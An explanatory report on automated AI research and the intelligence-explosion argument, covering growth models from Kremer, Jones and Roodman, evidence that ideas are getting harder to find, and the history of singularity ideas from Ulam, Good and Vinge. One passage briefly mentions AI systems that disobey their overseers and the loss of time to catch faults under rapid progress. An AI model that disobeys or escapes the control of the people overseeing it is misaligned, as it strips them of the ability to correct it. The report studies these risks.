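# Automated research, the intelligence explosion and technological change faster than society can adapt

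## The argument and the ideas it rests on

In automated research, AI systems do the work of scientists and engineers, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. Several companies are trying to automate research on AI itself, and their progress has revived an old speculation about machines that design better machines. If the speculation is correct, AI could improve many times faster than it does now, a speed-up called an *intelligence explosion*. Other technologies might then advance faster too, and laws, institutions and safeguards would have far less time than usual to adapt.

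For decades, mostly science fiction writers and a handful of mathematicians discussed the subject. In 2026, however, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues) urged governments to prepare for such an event. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of the neural-network methods behind current AI, and senior figures at the developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Other observers see little out of the ordinary. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, presents both the possibility of a feedback loop and a more ordinary interpretation, in which AI tools resemble the digital spreadsheets that replaced paper ones.

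### The argument in six steps

The case for worrying about very fast technological change runs as follows.

1. New technology comes from new ideas.
2. New ideas come from research effort: time spent looking for them, with the equipment the search requires.
3. AI systems could supply that effort, in a form that their owners can copy.
4. Better technology, and better AI above all, would yield still more research effort, so that progress feeds on itself.
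5. Technological change could then outrun adaptation, the changes in law, institutions, skills and safeguards by which a society manages a new technology.
6. Decisions made in haste during such a period could do lasting harm.

Each step of the argument can fail separately. Technology can spread and improve lives without many new ideas. Research effort may yield less and less, because the easy discoveries are made first. AI systems may do most of a researcher's tasks but lack the judgement to pick a promising question, in which case people remain the scarce input. The feedback may also be too weak to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) finds that this is possible in its models even when machines do all the research. Chan and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, concede that superhuman systems might not speed up other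 technology much, since experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and companies have to satisfy regulators. AI might also help institutions adapt, and a society that can reverse its mistakes is harmed less by making them quickly.

The feedback in step 4 gets most of the attention, but a good part of the argument would survive if it were refuted, because the problems in steps 5 and 6 do not strictly depend on it. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a simple example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If AI made AI research ten times faster and the multiple then stayed at ten, the curve of progress would keep its old shape, with no runaway, but a decade's worth of progress would still arrive every year. Ord thinks that this alone could be dangerously fast.

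### Why everyone can use the same idea

Economists call a good *nonrival* if one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and ideas are the standard example. Any number of hospitals can apply the knowledge that surgeons should wash their hands, whereas a hospital bed holds only one patient at a time. Patents and secrecy can still keep people from using an idea, and many ideas are useless to anyone who lacks the training or machinery to apply them.

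A discovery has to be made only once, but its value grows with the number of people who apply it. A training method that saves a tenth of the computing power works as well on a thousand AI models as on one. Doubling the number of researchers may therefore raise everyone's output, whereas doubling the number of bakers roughly doubles the amount of bread. This is why the supply of research effort matters so much to the argument.

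AI would make it possible to copy researchers as well as ideas. A second surgeon takes as many years to train as the first, but a trained AI model is a computer file that can be copied. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, bases its case on this property. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and copies running in parallel could add the equivalent of millions more. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010) surveyed growth models and similarly concluded that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once "mental capital" can be copied.

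The file is nonrival, but each running copy needs chips and electricity, which are rival. The available computing power therefore limits how much research effort can be copied.

### Three kinds of growth

Much of the debate depends on the shape of a growth curve. Let *A* be the level of something that grows, such as technology or the ability of AI systems, and *g* its growth rate. Growth is *exponential* when *g* stays constant, as with a bank balance at a fixed interest rate, so every doubling takes the same time. Growth is *superexponential* when *g* rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

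*Hyperbolic* growth is a special case of superexponential growth, in which the rate rises as a power of the level reached:

*g* = *k* × *A*^*B*, with *B* greater than zero.

Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^*B* and shortens the next doubling by the same factor. If *B* is 1, every doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers taking over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed would double the researchers' speed and so halve the time they needed for the next. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third half a year. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so in this model the speed becomes infinite after four years.

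All three curves in the table start with a doubling time of two years. In the middle row, the second doubling takes 1/2 as long as the first, the third takes 1/3 as long as the first, and the fourth takes 1/4 as long.

| Growth | Length of doublings 1 to 5, in years | Years for 10 doublings | Years for 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Superexponential, never infinite | 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5, 0.4 | 5.9 | 10.4 |
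| Hyperbolic (*B* = 1) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | just under 4 | just under 4 |

The middle row is easy to overlook because, in the formula economists usually use, every superexponential curve is also hyperbolic. Ord shows that this is an artefact of the formula. Growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the month after is superexponential, but if the pattern continued, the curve would still be finite at every date. He also argues that a real feedback loop would probably resemble the middle row more than the last, because each round of building a better AI takes some time, and that time is unlikely to shrink to zero.

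Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand. An exponential process that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow that much, while the two accelerating processes take four to six. For people living through the change, the difference between the two accelerating processes matters far less than the difference between either of them and the exponential one.

The argument doesn't require anyone to believe that growth will become infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field does. Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has led people to dismiss the subject as unphysical. A hyperbola may describe a process well for a long time and then stop fitting, just as an exponential describes the growth of bacteria until their food runs out. Economists have also fitted hyperbolas to historical data, as Michael Kremer did in 1993 for a million years of human population.

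### Where the ideas came from

The earliest text that writers on the subject usually cite is *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity. Ulam wrote one sentence on the matter, and it does not include a date or mention thinking machines. In a 1955 article, excerpted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, von Neumann himself wrote on a similar theme, saying that even technological changes smaller than those then expected "profoundly transform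 political and social relationships".

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, brought machines into the argument in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

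Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often omit this condition. Sandberg ends his quotation just before those words, as does Eliezer Yudkowsky in a 2013 paper. Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but said it was uncertain whether that value was positive or negative.

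The weak point in his reasoning is the word "unquestionably". A machine's ability to design a better machine doesn't determine how much better the new one will be, or how long the next improvement will take. Cunningham and colleagues single out the sentence containing that word for this reason. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the process has to wait for some input that the machine cannot provide, the sequence may slow down and stop.

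*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the singularity its modern meaning. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented the essay at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. His central analogy was with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions by letting animals live or die, while people can try out possibilities in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this even faster would open a gap between themselves and humans as wide as the one between humans and other animals, and at that point "our models must be discarded". He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

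Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge himself considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity, and thought that without them there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He meant this as the lesser prospect, but it is also a fair description of the danger in step 5.

### What "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" mean

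By 2010 Sandberg had listed nine meanings of "technological singularity". Most uses fall into three groups, which Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls schools, according to the online forum LessWrong. The first is *accelerating change*, the claim that technology improves at an ever faster pace; its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The second is a *limit to prediction*, Vinge's idea that people cannot foresee what minds smarter than their own will do. The third is Good's *intelligence explosion*.

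Any of these could come true without the others. Sandberg, for example, describes machine intelligence rising at a steady pace from a very low level. It attracts little notice until it crosses the narrow range between a dull person and a brilliant one, which looks like a sudden leap. Prediction might fail at that point even though progress had not sped up.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) draws a related distinction between the thesis of an intelligence explosion and that of a general economic speed-up. Its example is a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers run simulations of scanned human brains as workers. The world economy in that model doubles within months, but nobody in it is smarter than the smartest human, and the equations don't include minds that invent better minds. AI systems might also improve rapidly at AI research while output in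 the rest of the economy hardly changed, so evidence for one thesis is at best indirect evidence for the other.

"Intelligence explosion" has no agreed definition. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it to mean that AI-driven progress compresses years of advances into months or less. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, requires only that a feedback loop make AI progress "very fast" in its paper *Three types of intelligence explosion*. Two people can therefore disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible while expecting the same events.

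From here on, this report uses "intelligence explosion" as Chan and colleagues define it. The infinite version has a clean mathematical test, but Ord shows that no measurement over a finite range could confirm or exclude it without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. Chan and colleagues' definition is in months and years, which are also the timescales on which legislatures, courts and vaccine factories work. It is somewhat vague, because "years of progress" presupposes a yardstick for progress and a normal pace to compare with, and they admit that a precise version is tricky. They also hold that an explosion driven by software alone requires progress that keeps speeding up without more people or chips, but the wording of their definition doesn't require this acceleration. At a constant ten times today's pace, three years of progress would take less than four months, which would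 be an intelligence explosion in the plain sense of their words.

### Speed without preparation

The argument in six steps applies even if AI systems obey the people in charge of them. It concerns a poorly planned acceleration, in which new abilities arrive before anyone has worked out how to use them, limit them or defend against them. Even a machine as docile as Good required would serve whoever controlled it. Many warnings about advanced AI concern systems that disobey, and great speed would make that problem worse, because people would have less time to find faults in one system before the next was built on it.

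Chan and colleagues give an example from biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into one person after another. The defenders therefore fall behind even though every AI system does what its user wants. A state could also turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might strike first. Within a state, a leader who had automated the key functions of government would need fewer people to go along with an unlawful order.

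Rapid progress also gives society fewer chances to learn from AI systems. If each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, society can discover the harms of moderately capable systems and respond before stronger ones appear. Ord warns that larger jumps between systems would remove this opportunity.

The same acceleration could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and Chan and colleagues count delay among the drawbacks that governments must weigh. They argue for planning ahead because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, and a government that waits until an intelligence explosion is visible may have only months.

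## How people, ideas and output feed one another

For most of history, the only way to get more research effort was to have more people. Hardly any were researchers in the modern sense, but a farmer who noticed that one strain of wheat survived the frost was also looking for ideas. More people found more ideas, and better ideas raised output, which before industry was mostly food. More food kept more people alive, so each round of this loop left more people looking for ideas than the last.

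The loop between people, ideas and output is the closest precedent for the feedback that automated research might start. It is also the mechanism behind the *historical singularity thesis*, the claim that economic growth has sped up over millennia as the economy grew, so that extending the long-run curve gives infinite output at a finite date. Economists still dispute whether the historical data fit that claim, but a few lines of algebra are enough to describe the mechanism.

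### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from three assumptions. The first concerns output, which depends on technology (*A*), population (*P*) and a fixed amount of land:

output = *A* × *P*^α, with α between 0 and 1.

Because α is below 1, each extra person on the same land adds less food than the one before. If α is 2/3, ten per cent more people grow only about 6.6 per cent more food.

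Economists call the second assumption Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus. Population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when income is below it. In the simplest version this happens at once, so income never moves, and better technology leads to more people instead of richer ones. To see how many more, suppose that population rises by 1 per cent. The extra hands raise output by α per cent, and technology has to supply the remaining 1 − α per cent if nobody is to become poorer. Therefore

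growth rate of *P* = growth rate of *A* ÷ (1 − α).

With α at 2/3, technology that is 1 per cent better supports 3 per cent more people.

Kremer's third assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and that an invention improves technology by a certain percentage. Twice as many people then make technology grow twice as fast:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *P*, where *c* measures how inventive people are.

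Putting the last two equations together gives

growth rate of *P* = *c* ÷ (1 − α) × *P*.

The growth rate of population is proportional to population. This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent *B* of 1. Because income per person stays the same, total output follows the same curve. The result depends on ideas being nonrival, meaning that one invention can serve a population of any size.

The Malthusian assumption is consistent with the long history of living standards. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) notes that they seem to have risen very little for thousands of years, while technology improved and population grew enormously, and then rose dramatically in less than two centuries. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor 2011) compares countries to test the theory's central claim that, before industrialization, better technology raised incomes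 only temporarily and eventually led to a larger but not significantly richer population.

Kremer points out that his model does not imply that populous countries should be especially inventive, and many have not been. Belgium is rich because it can use technology invented elsewhere, so the relevant population is everyone whose ideas can reach a place, even if they take centuries to arrive. A fair test of the model therefore needs societies that had no contact with one another. Kremer found that among such societies, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change.

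Poverty could still be a problem for Kremer's model, because poor people may have less chance to invent. A sudden surge of births would then lower incomes and might reduce the total number of inventions. Assuming land's share of output is one third, Kremer calculates that the total would fall only if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. He also thinks the effect disappears over long periods, because in his model population grows in response to better technology, without lowering income.

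### A curve that ends on a date

The exponent in the simple model is 1 because each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage. If each invention adds a fixed amount instead, later inventions matter less in percentage terms, and Kremer's exponent falls to about 0.67. The loop is weaker, but any *B* above zero still gives a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date.

If *B* = 0.55, each doubling of output takes 2^−0.55, or about 0.68, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the second takes about 68.

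| Doubling | Time it takes | Years since the start | Output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 years | 100 | 2 |
| 2nd | 68 years | 168 | 4 |
| 3rd | 47 years | 215 | 8 |
| 4th | 32 years | 247 | 16 |
| 5th | 22 years | 269 | 32 |
| 10th | 3.2 years | 308.5 | about 1,000 |
| 20th | 26 days | 315.3 | about 1 million |

The doubling times form a geometric series that sums to 100 ÷ (1 − 0.683), or about 315 years, at which point the curve reaches infinity. A smaller positive *B* only delays this. At *B* = 0.1, if the first doubling still takes a century, the curve reaches infinity after roughly 1,500 years. At *B* = 0, growth is ordinary exponential growth and never reaches infinity in finite time.

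No real quantity can grow this way. Suppose the table describes a population whose parents are 25 years old, on average, when their children are born. The fifth doubling, which takes 22 years, requires each couple to raise between four and five surviving children. The seventh takes ten years and requires eleven children per couple. The tenth is impossible. Goods face similar limits, since factories take time to build and need materials that have to be mined.

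The infinity comes from the assumption that population adjusts instantly. Kremer makes this assumption to keep the algebra simple, and he explains why it must eventually fail. Population can respond to income only so fast, while technology in the model grows at an accelerating rate, so at some point births can no longer keep up. In 1960, three electrical engineers, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, fitted a curve of this type to world population and projected that it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, which Kremer presumes was a joke.

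### How the loop broke

World population stopped following the curve well before then. In Kremer's data it grew by 0.9 per cent a year in the 1920s, 1.8 per cent in the 1950s and 2.0 per cent in the 1960s. Growth then slowed to 1.9 per cent in the 1970s and 1.8 per cent in the 1980s. Population was 47 per cent larger in 1980 than in 1960, so under the simple model the growth rate should also have risen by 47 per cent, to about 3 per cent a year.

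In Kremer's fuller model, population responds to income at a realistic speed, and the break happens in two stages. First, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so some of the gain stays with the people already alive and income per person rises. Second, once income is high enough, people have fewer children. War, famine and crowding had little to do with the break. Kremer lists several explanations that economists have proposed for the fall in births: parents give up more income for each hour they spend on children as wages rise, women's time in particular becomes more valuable, families invest more in education, and the support that passes between parents and children changes. This fall is the later part of what demographers call the *demographic transition*.

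Output kept growing, but it went into consumption, schools and machines instead of a larger population. The machines raised output further, but until recently they could not take part in research. A power loom could do the work of many hand weavers, but people still had to design better looms. On this account, growth stopped accelerating in the second half of the twentieth century because extra output no longer led to more inventors.

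Part of this account needs correcting, because the number of researchers kept growing after birth rates fell. Rich countries moved a rising share of their people into research, and research effort in the United States grew much faster than the population. If technology advanced in proportion to the number of researchers, growth should have kept accelerating after 1960. It did not, so something must have offset the extra effort.

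### When each idea makes the next one harder

Charles Jones proposed an explanation in the 1990s, and much of the later work on the subject uses his equation. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods from the research group Epoch AI, take it as their starting point:

new ideas per year = θ × (research effort)^λ × (stock of ideas)^φ

Here θ (theta) is a constant, and the two exponents carry the argument.

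The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the number of new ideas depends on how many researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, an effect known as "stepping on toes". A value above 1 is also possible, since a larger community allows more contact and finer specialisation.

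The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect present ones. Past discoveries can make new ones easier, as the microscope did for biologists, or harder, if the easy discoveries have already been made. The table shows what happens when the stock of ideas doubles and research effort stays the same.

| φ | New ideas per year | Growth rate of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as many | doubles |
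| 1 | twice as many | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | falls by 29 per cent |
| 0 | unchanged | halves |
| −1 | half as many | falls by three quarters |

Many growth models, including the simple version of Kremer's, assume that φ is 1. A constant number of researchers then keeps technology growing at a constant rate forever. Jones considered that value arbitrary and thought φ was more plausibly below 1, in which case the same constant number of researchers produces slower and slower growth.

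If φ were above 1, technology would grow at a rising rate even with a constant population, so the ancient population loop would be unnecessary. Kremer shows that a φ of about 4, with no role for population, would fit the long acceleration of the past. But the doubling of technology that he thinks took place after the Second World War would then have multiplied the growth rate by eight, and growth did not rise by anything close to that. φ could have been 4 for most of history and then dropped, but Kremer finds this less plausible than a model in which research needs people, partly because modern science builds on earlier results more systematically than tinkerers did.

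### How much harder ideas have become

Jones based his case on totals for the whole economy. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) checked it product by product in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, comparing progress in several industries with the effort behind it. The 2020 published version is now the standard reference on the question. They define *research productivity* as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of people working to improve it. If research productivity is constant, a team of fixed size can keep improving a technology by the same percentage each year.

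A headcount is an awkward measure of research effort, because laboratories also buy equipment and new recruits may be less talented than existing researchers. Bloom and colleagues therefore divided spending on research and development by the average earnings of highly educated workers. This gives an "effective" number of researchers, in which less talented recruits count for less because they earn less.

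For the economy as a whole, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress by *total factor productivity*, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Since the 1930s, research effort in the United States has risen 23-fold, while productivity growth has declined somewhat. Research productivity, the growth produced per unit of research effort, has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1 per cent a year.

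Some economists argued that totals like these could hide what happens within each product line. A growing economy makes more kinds of product, so the extra researchers may have spread out over more products, with as many on each as before and research on each as productive as ever. Single industries offer a way to test this explanation, and computer chips are the clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, which is steady growth of 35 per cent a year. Over the same period, research effort grew 18-fold, so research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year.

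The figure of 18 depends on which spending is counted. Bloom and colleagues tried other ways of counting it and got figures between 8 and 26 for the whole industry. The figure for Intel alone is 347, but Intel accounted for just 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so looking only at firms that became famous can be very misleading. Help from other fields, such as a discovery in materials science that improves chips, would make chip research look more productive than it was, so it would not explain the decline.

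The evidence from farming is similar but less consistent. Research productivity for seed yields fell by about 5 per cent a year. In the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Clancy examines each crop separately. Research on corn and soybeans grew 6-fold when work on pesticides and fertilisers is included, and more than 20-fold when only breeding and engineering are counted, yet yields grew no faster. Cotton and wheat are weaker evidence of falling productivity because research spending on them hardly changed for long periods.

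Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also fell by around 5 per cent a year in medicine, where they measured progress by falling deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85 per cent of the individual firms they sampled, by an average of about 10 per cent a year, though the data for firms are poorer. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 study by Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside America and found the same pattern.

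The main dispute is over how to measure ideas. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises a technology by a fixed percentage, so if going from 100 bushels an acre to 110 is one unit of progress, going from 200 to 210 is only half a unit. Critics whose views the OECD summarises doubt that this is the right measure of whether ideas are harder to find. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the 2017 paper, asks why a fixed percentage should be the benchmark. If a research team of constant size adds ten bushels an acre every decade, one could fairly say that ideas are as easy to find as ever.

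Bloom and colleagues largely accept this. They write that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. In the Jones equation, the critics' farmers have a φ of 0, so ideas arrive at a steady pace while the growth rate falls. The two sides can therefore agree on the facts and disagree about the word "harder", and that disagreement doesn't affect a forecast of growth rates.

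A more serious doubt concerns the exponents. Erdil and colleagues report that in many practical cases no available measure of research effort fits the record of progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). They don't conclude that research is useless, since effort and progress both tend to rise smoothly and researchers often cannot tell which effort produced which progress. Bloom and colleagues gave up on analyzing the falling price of light because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed, and nobody knew how to add up the research behind them. The decline in research productivity is fairly well established, but any exact value for λ or φ is much less certain.

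### Running to stand still

The Jones equation shows why steady growth now requires ever more researchers. Dividing both sides by the stock of ideas gives

growth rate of ideas = θ × (research effort)^λ ÷ (stock of ideas)^(1 − φ).

With φ below 1, the bottom of the fraction grows as ideas accumulate. The growth rate can stay constant only if the top grows equally fast, and for that λ times the growth rate of effort must equal 1 − φ times the growth rate of ideas. In other words,

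growth rate of ideas = λ ÷ (1 − φ) × growth rate of research effort.

The *returns to research*, or *r*, equals λ ÷ (1 − φ). It is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If effort stops growing, technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation* quotes Bloom and colleagues' summary that American research productivity halves every 13 years. Constant growth therefore requires research effort to double every 13 years, a roughly 16-fold increase over half a century.

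Chips improved by 35 per cent a year while research effort on them grew by 6.8 per cent a year, which implies an *r* of about 5. For technology in the whole economy, *r* is about 0.5, assuming that technology grew by 2 per cent a year, a round figure that Kremer uses, while research effort grew by 4.3 per cent. These ratios are crude, but the difference is large. The rapid improvement in chips is the main reason that chip research became less productive so quickly.

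Kremer got a much higher *r* for the economy, about 2, from a λ of 1.2 and a φ of 0.4. He assumed that the population of the technologically leading countries grew by 1 per cent a year and technology by 2 per cent, and combined the steady-growth formula with the long historical acceleration. The difference from 0.5 comes mostly from what counts as effort. Kremer used population growth, but research effort grew about four times as fast because a rising share of people went into research.

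Direct estimates of the exponents vary widely. Two meta-analyses cited by Erdil and colleagues find that existing ideas make new ones only slightly harder to find in percentage terms, and that adding researchers brings fairly strong diminishing returns. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists values from 0.10 to 0.85 for the exponent on effort and from 0.02 to 1.44 for the exponent on the stock of ideas. Many of these studies count patents, which depend on patent law as well as on discovery. Kremer's λ of 1.2 is above the range for effort, so his calculation looks optimistic.

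A society can increase its research effort for a long time by moving a larger share of its people into research, as the United States did, but that share cannot exceed 100%. Once the share stops rising, research effort grows only as fast as the population. If the population also stops growing, the growth rate of technology gradually falls towards zero.

### What automation would change

The demographic transition cut the link from output back to research effort, and machines that do research would create a new one. A country that becomes twice as rich does not have twice as many children, but it could buy twice as many chips and run twice as many AI researchers on them.

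Kremer's algebra, with machines in place of people, gives a rough estimate of whether that would be enough to bring back the old acceleration even though ideas are getting harder to find. The calculation assumes that research effort and the stock of machines both grow at the same rate as output. In it, *s* is the share in production of the inputs that extra output cannot increase, such as land.

When output doubles, research effort doubles too and yields 2^λ times as many ideas. Technology did not have to double to bring this about, because extra machines supplied most of the extra output. It had to rise only by a factor of 2^*s*, and that is all the added difficulty that researchers now face. The exponent of the hyperbola is therefore

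*B* = λ − *s* × (1 − φ),

which is above zero whenever *r* is greater than *s*. The table applies this test with *r* at 0.5. The shares are illustrative figures that Kremer uses: one third for land in a farming economy, and for a modern one 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land.

| Situation | Inputs that output cannot multiply | *s* | Growth keeps accelerating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming economy, population follows output | land | 0.33 | yes |
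| Machines do the research, people do the other work | labour and land | 0.7 | no |
| Machines do the research and the other work | land | 0.1 | yes |

On these numbers, automating only research would not restart the loop for the whole economy. A sudden increase in research effort would speed up technological progress for a time, possibly by a lot, but each further gain in output would fund too little extra research to offset the rising difficulty of research. If machines could also do the other work, the loop would be stronger than it was for Kremer's farmers, because land matters less in a modern economy.

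Both answers depend on *r*, which varies enormously between fields. If *r* is above 1, as it has been for chips, at near 5, research could accelerate even if only the technology's own progress increased research effort. AI software has its own *r*, and AI researchers whose work made AI researchers cheaper to run would directly increase the research effort in that field.

The calculation also assumes that machines can replace human researchers completely. If some essential part of research still needs a person, research effort will no longer grow as fast as output, and the number of people will again determine the pace of research.

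## Does the historical record show accelerating growth?

If people, ideas and output reinforced one another for thousands of years, growth should have been faster in the year 1000 than in 3000 BCE, and faster still in 1500, long before the steam engine. According to the historical singularity thesis, growth did accelerate this way, and regularly enough that one can extend the curve into the future.

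Everyone accepts that growth is much faster now than in antiquity. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took millennia. The disagreement is over whether the growth rate rose gradually in between, or stayed low for a long time and then jumped.

### A date for infinite population

The most famous attempt to extend the curve is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which looked for a kind of growth that would fit 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years. In exponential growth, people don't affect one another's rate of increase, so two towns that each grow by 1 per cent a year would still grow by 1 per cent if they merged. Real people compete for food, which slows growth, and copy one another's inventions, which speeds it up. The paper therefore let the growth rate depend on the size of the population.

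According to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the best fit had an exponent *B* of about 1, and the curve reached infinity on that date. The projection held only if population kept growing as it had for two millennia, and Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe this would happen.

The forecast held up well at first. If *B* is 1, the curve's growth rate in any year is 1 divided by the number of years left before 2026. That gives 1.7 per cent for 1968, when world population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent. By 1987 the curve's rate had risen to 2.5 per cent, while actual growth had dropped to about 1.8. Population was still above the curve because of its earlier lead, and Umpleby published a note in *Science* that year titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms finds it ahead in 1994 too, halfway to the date, although IBTimes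 UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that growth fell behind the curve from around 1993.

World population kept matching the curve for about 25 years after its growth rate began to fall. A good fit to the level of a series is therefore weak evidence that the process behind it still operates. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) reports that the United Nations now expects world population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

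### Roodman's simulated histories

Births fell but output kept growing, so later work mostly looks at gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough statistical treatment. Its series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 prices) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

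Most earlier researchers had drawn a smooth curve through such numbers. Roodman wanted to allow for luck, since a plague or an early invention alters everything that comes after it. In his model, simplified, at every instant

growth rate of output = *s* × output^*B* + δ + a random shock.

The part with *B* gives the same hyperbolic growth as Kremer's model. The constant *s* sets its overall pace, and δ (delta) allows for a steady loss, such as forgotten skills. A shock changes the level of output and therefore all later growth. Roodman looked for the values of *s*, *B*, δ and the size of the shocks that make the actual series most likely.

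Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When he ran the fitted model forward from 10,000 BCE, the runs produced very different histories. In one of twenty runs, output explodes by 3000 BCE, and in some others it has not done so by 5000 CE. The real series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 runs, which is a close fit for an equation with four adjustable numbers. In runs that start from actual output in 2019, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible but not inevitable, but the chance of a run never reaching it was 1 in 10^69.

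Roodman then tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and checking where the next observation fell among the predictions. If the model were right, the observations would scatter evenly, without runs of high or low values. Instead, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, and all four values since 1990 were low. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, and that his model cannot fully accommodate an event as large and sudden as the industrial revolution.

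He also does not expect infinite output. The model leaves out the time innovations take to spread, the ways people change their behaviour, and the limits of energy and natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that production uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He reads this result as a sign that a system that grows faster as it gets bigger is unstable, so it may soar or crash but is unlikely to settle down. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion, if there is one.

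### How firm is the date?

The date varies considerably with the data used. The table compares von Foerster's result with several reported in Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). One row uses figures from the economist Bradford DeLong, who estimated ancient incomes by a different method.

| Data | *B* | Date of infinity (median for Roodman) |
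|---|---|---|
| World population over two millennia, to 1958 (von Foerster and colleagues) | about 1 | 2026 |
| World output, 10,000 BCE to 2000, DeLong's figures | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World output, 10,000 BCE to 2000, Roodman's figures | 0.60 | 2031 |
| World output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 (Roodman's preferred version) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, but from 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
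| World population, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | about 0.5 | 2175 |

In the third and fourth rows, the projected date of infinite output is 31 years away as of 2000 and still 28 years away as of 2019. The model bases its forecast on the current level of output, not on how fast output has been growing lately. A curve with *B* at 0.55 that ends in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, but actual growth since 2000 had averaged 3.7 per cent. The projected date therefore assumes that the world economy returns to the curve immediately. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who is otherwise sympathetic to Roodman's approach, objected that the model doesn't account for the tendency of slow doublings to follow slow doublings.

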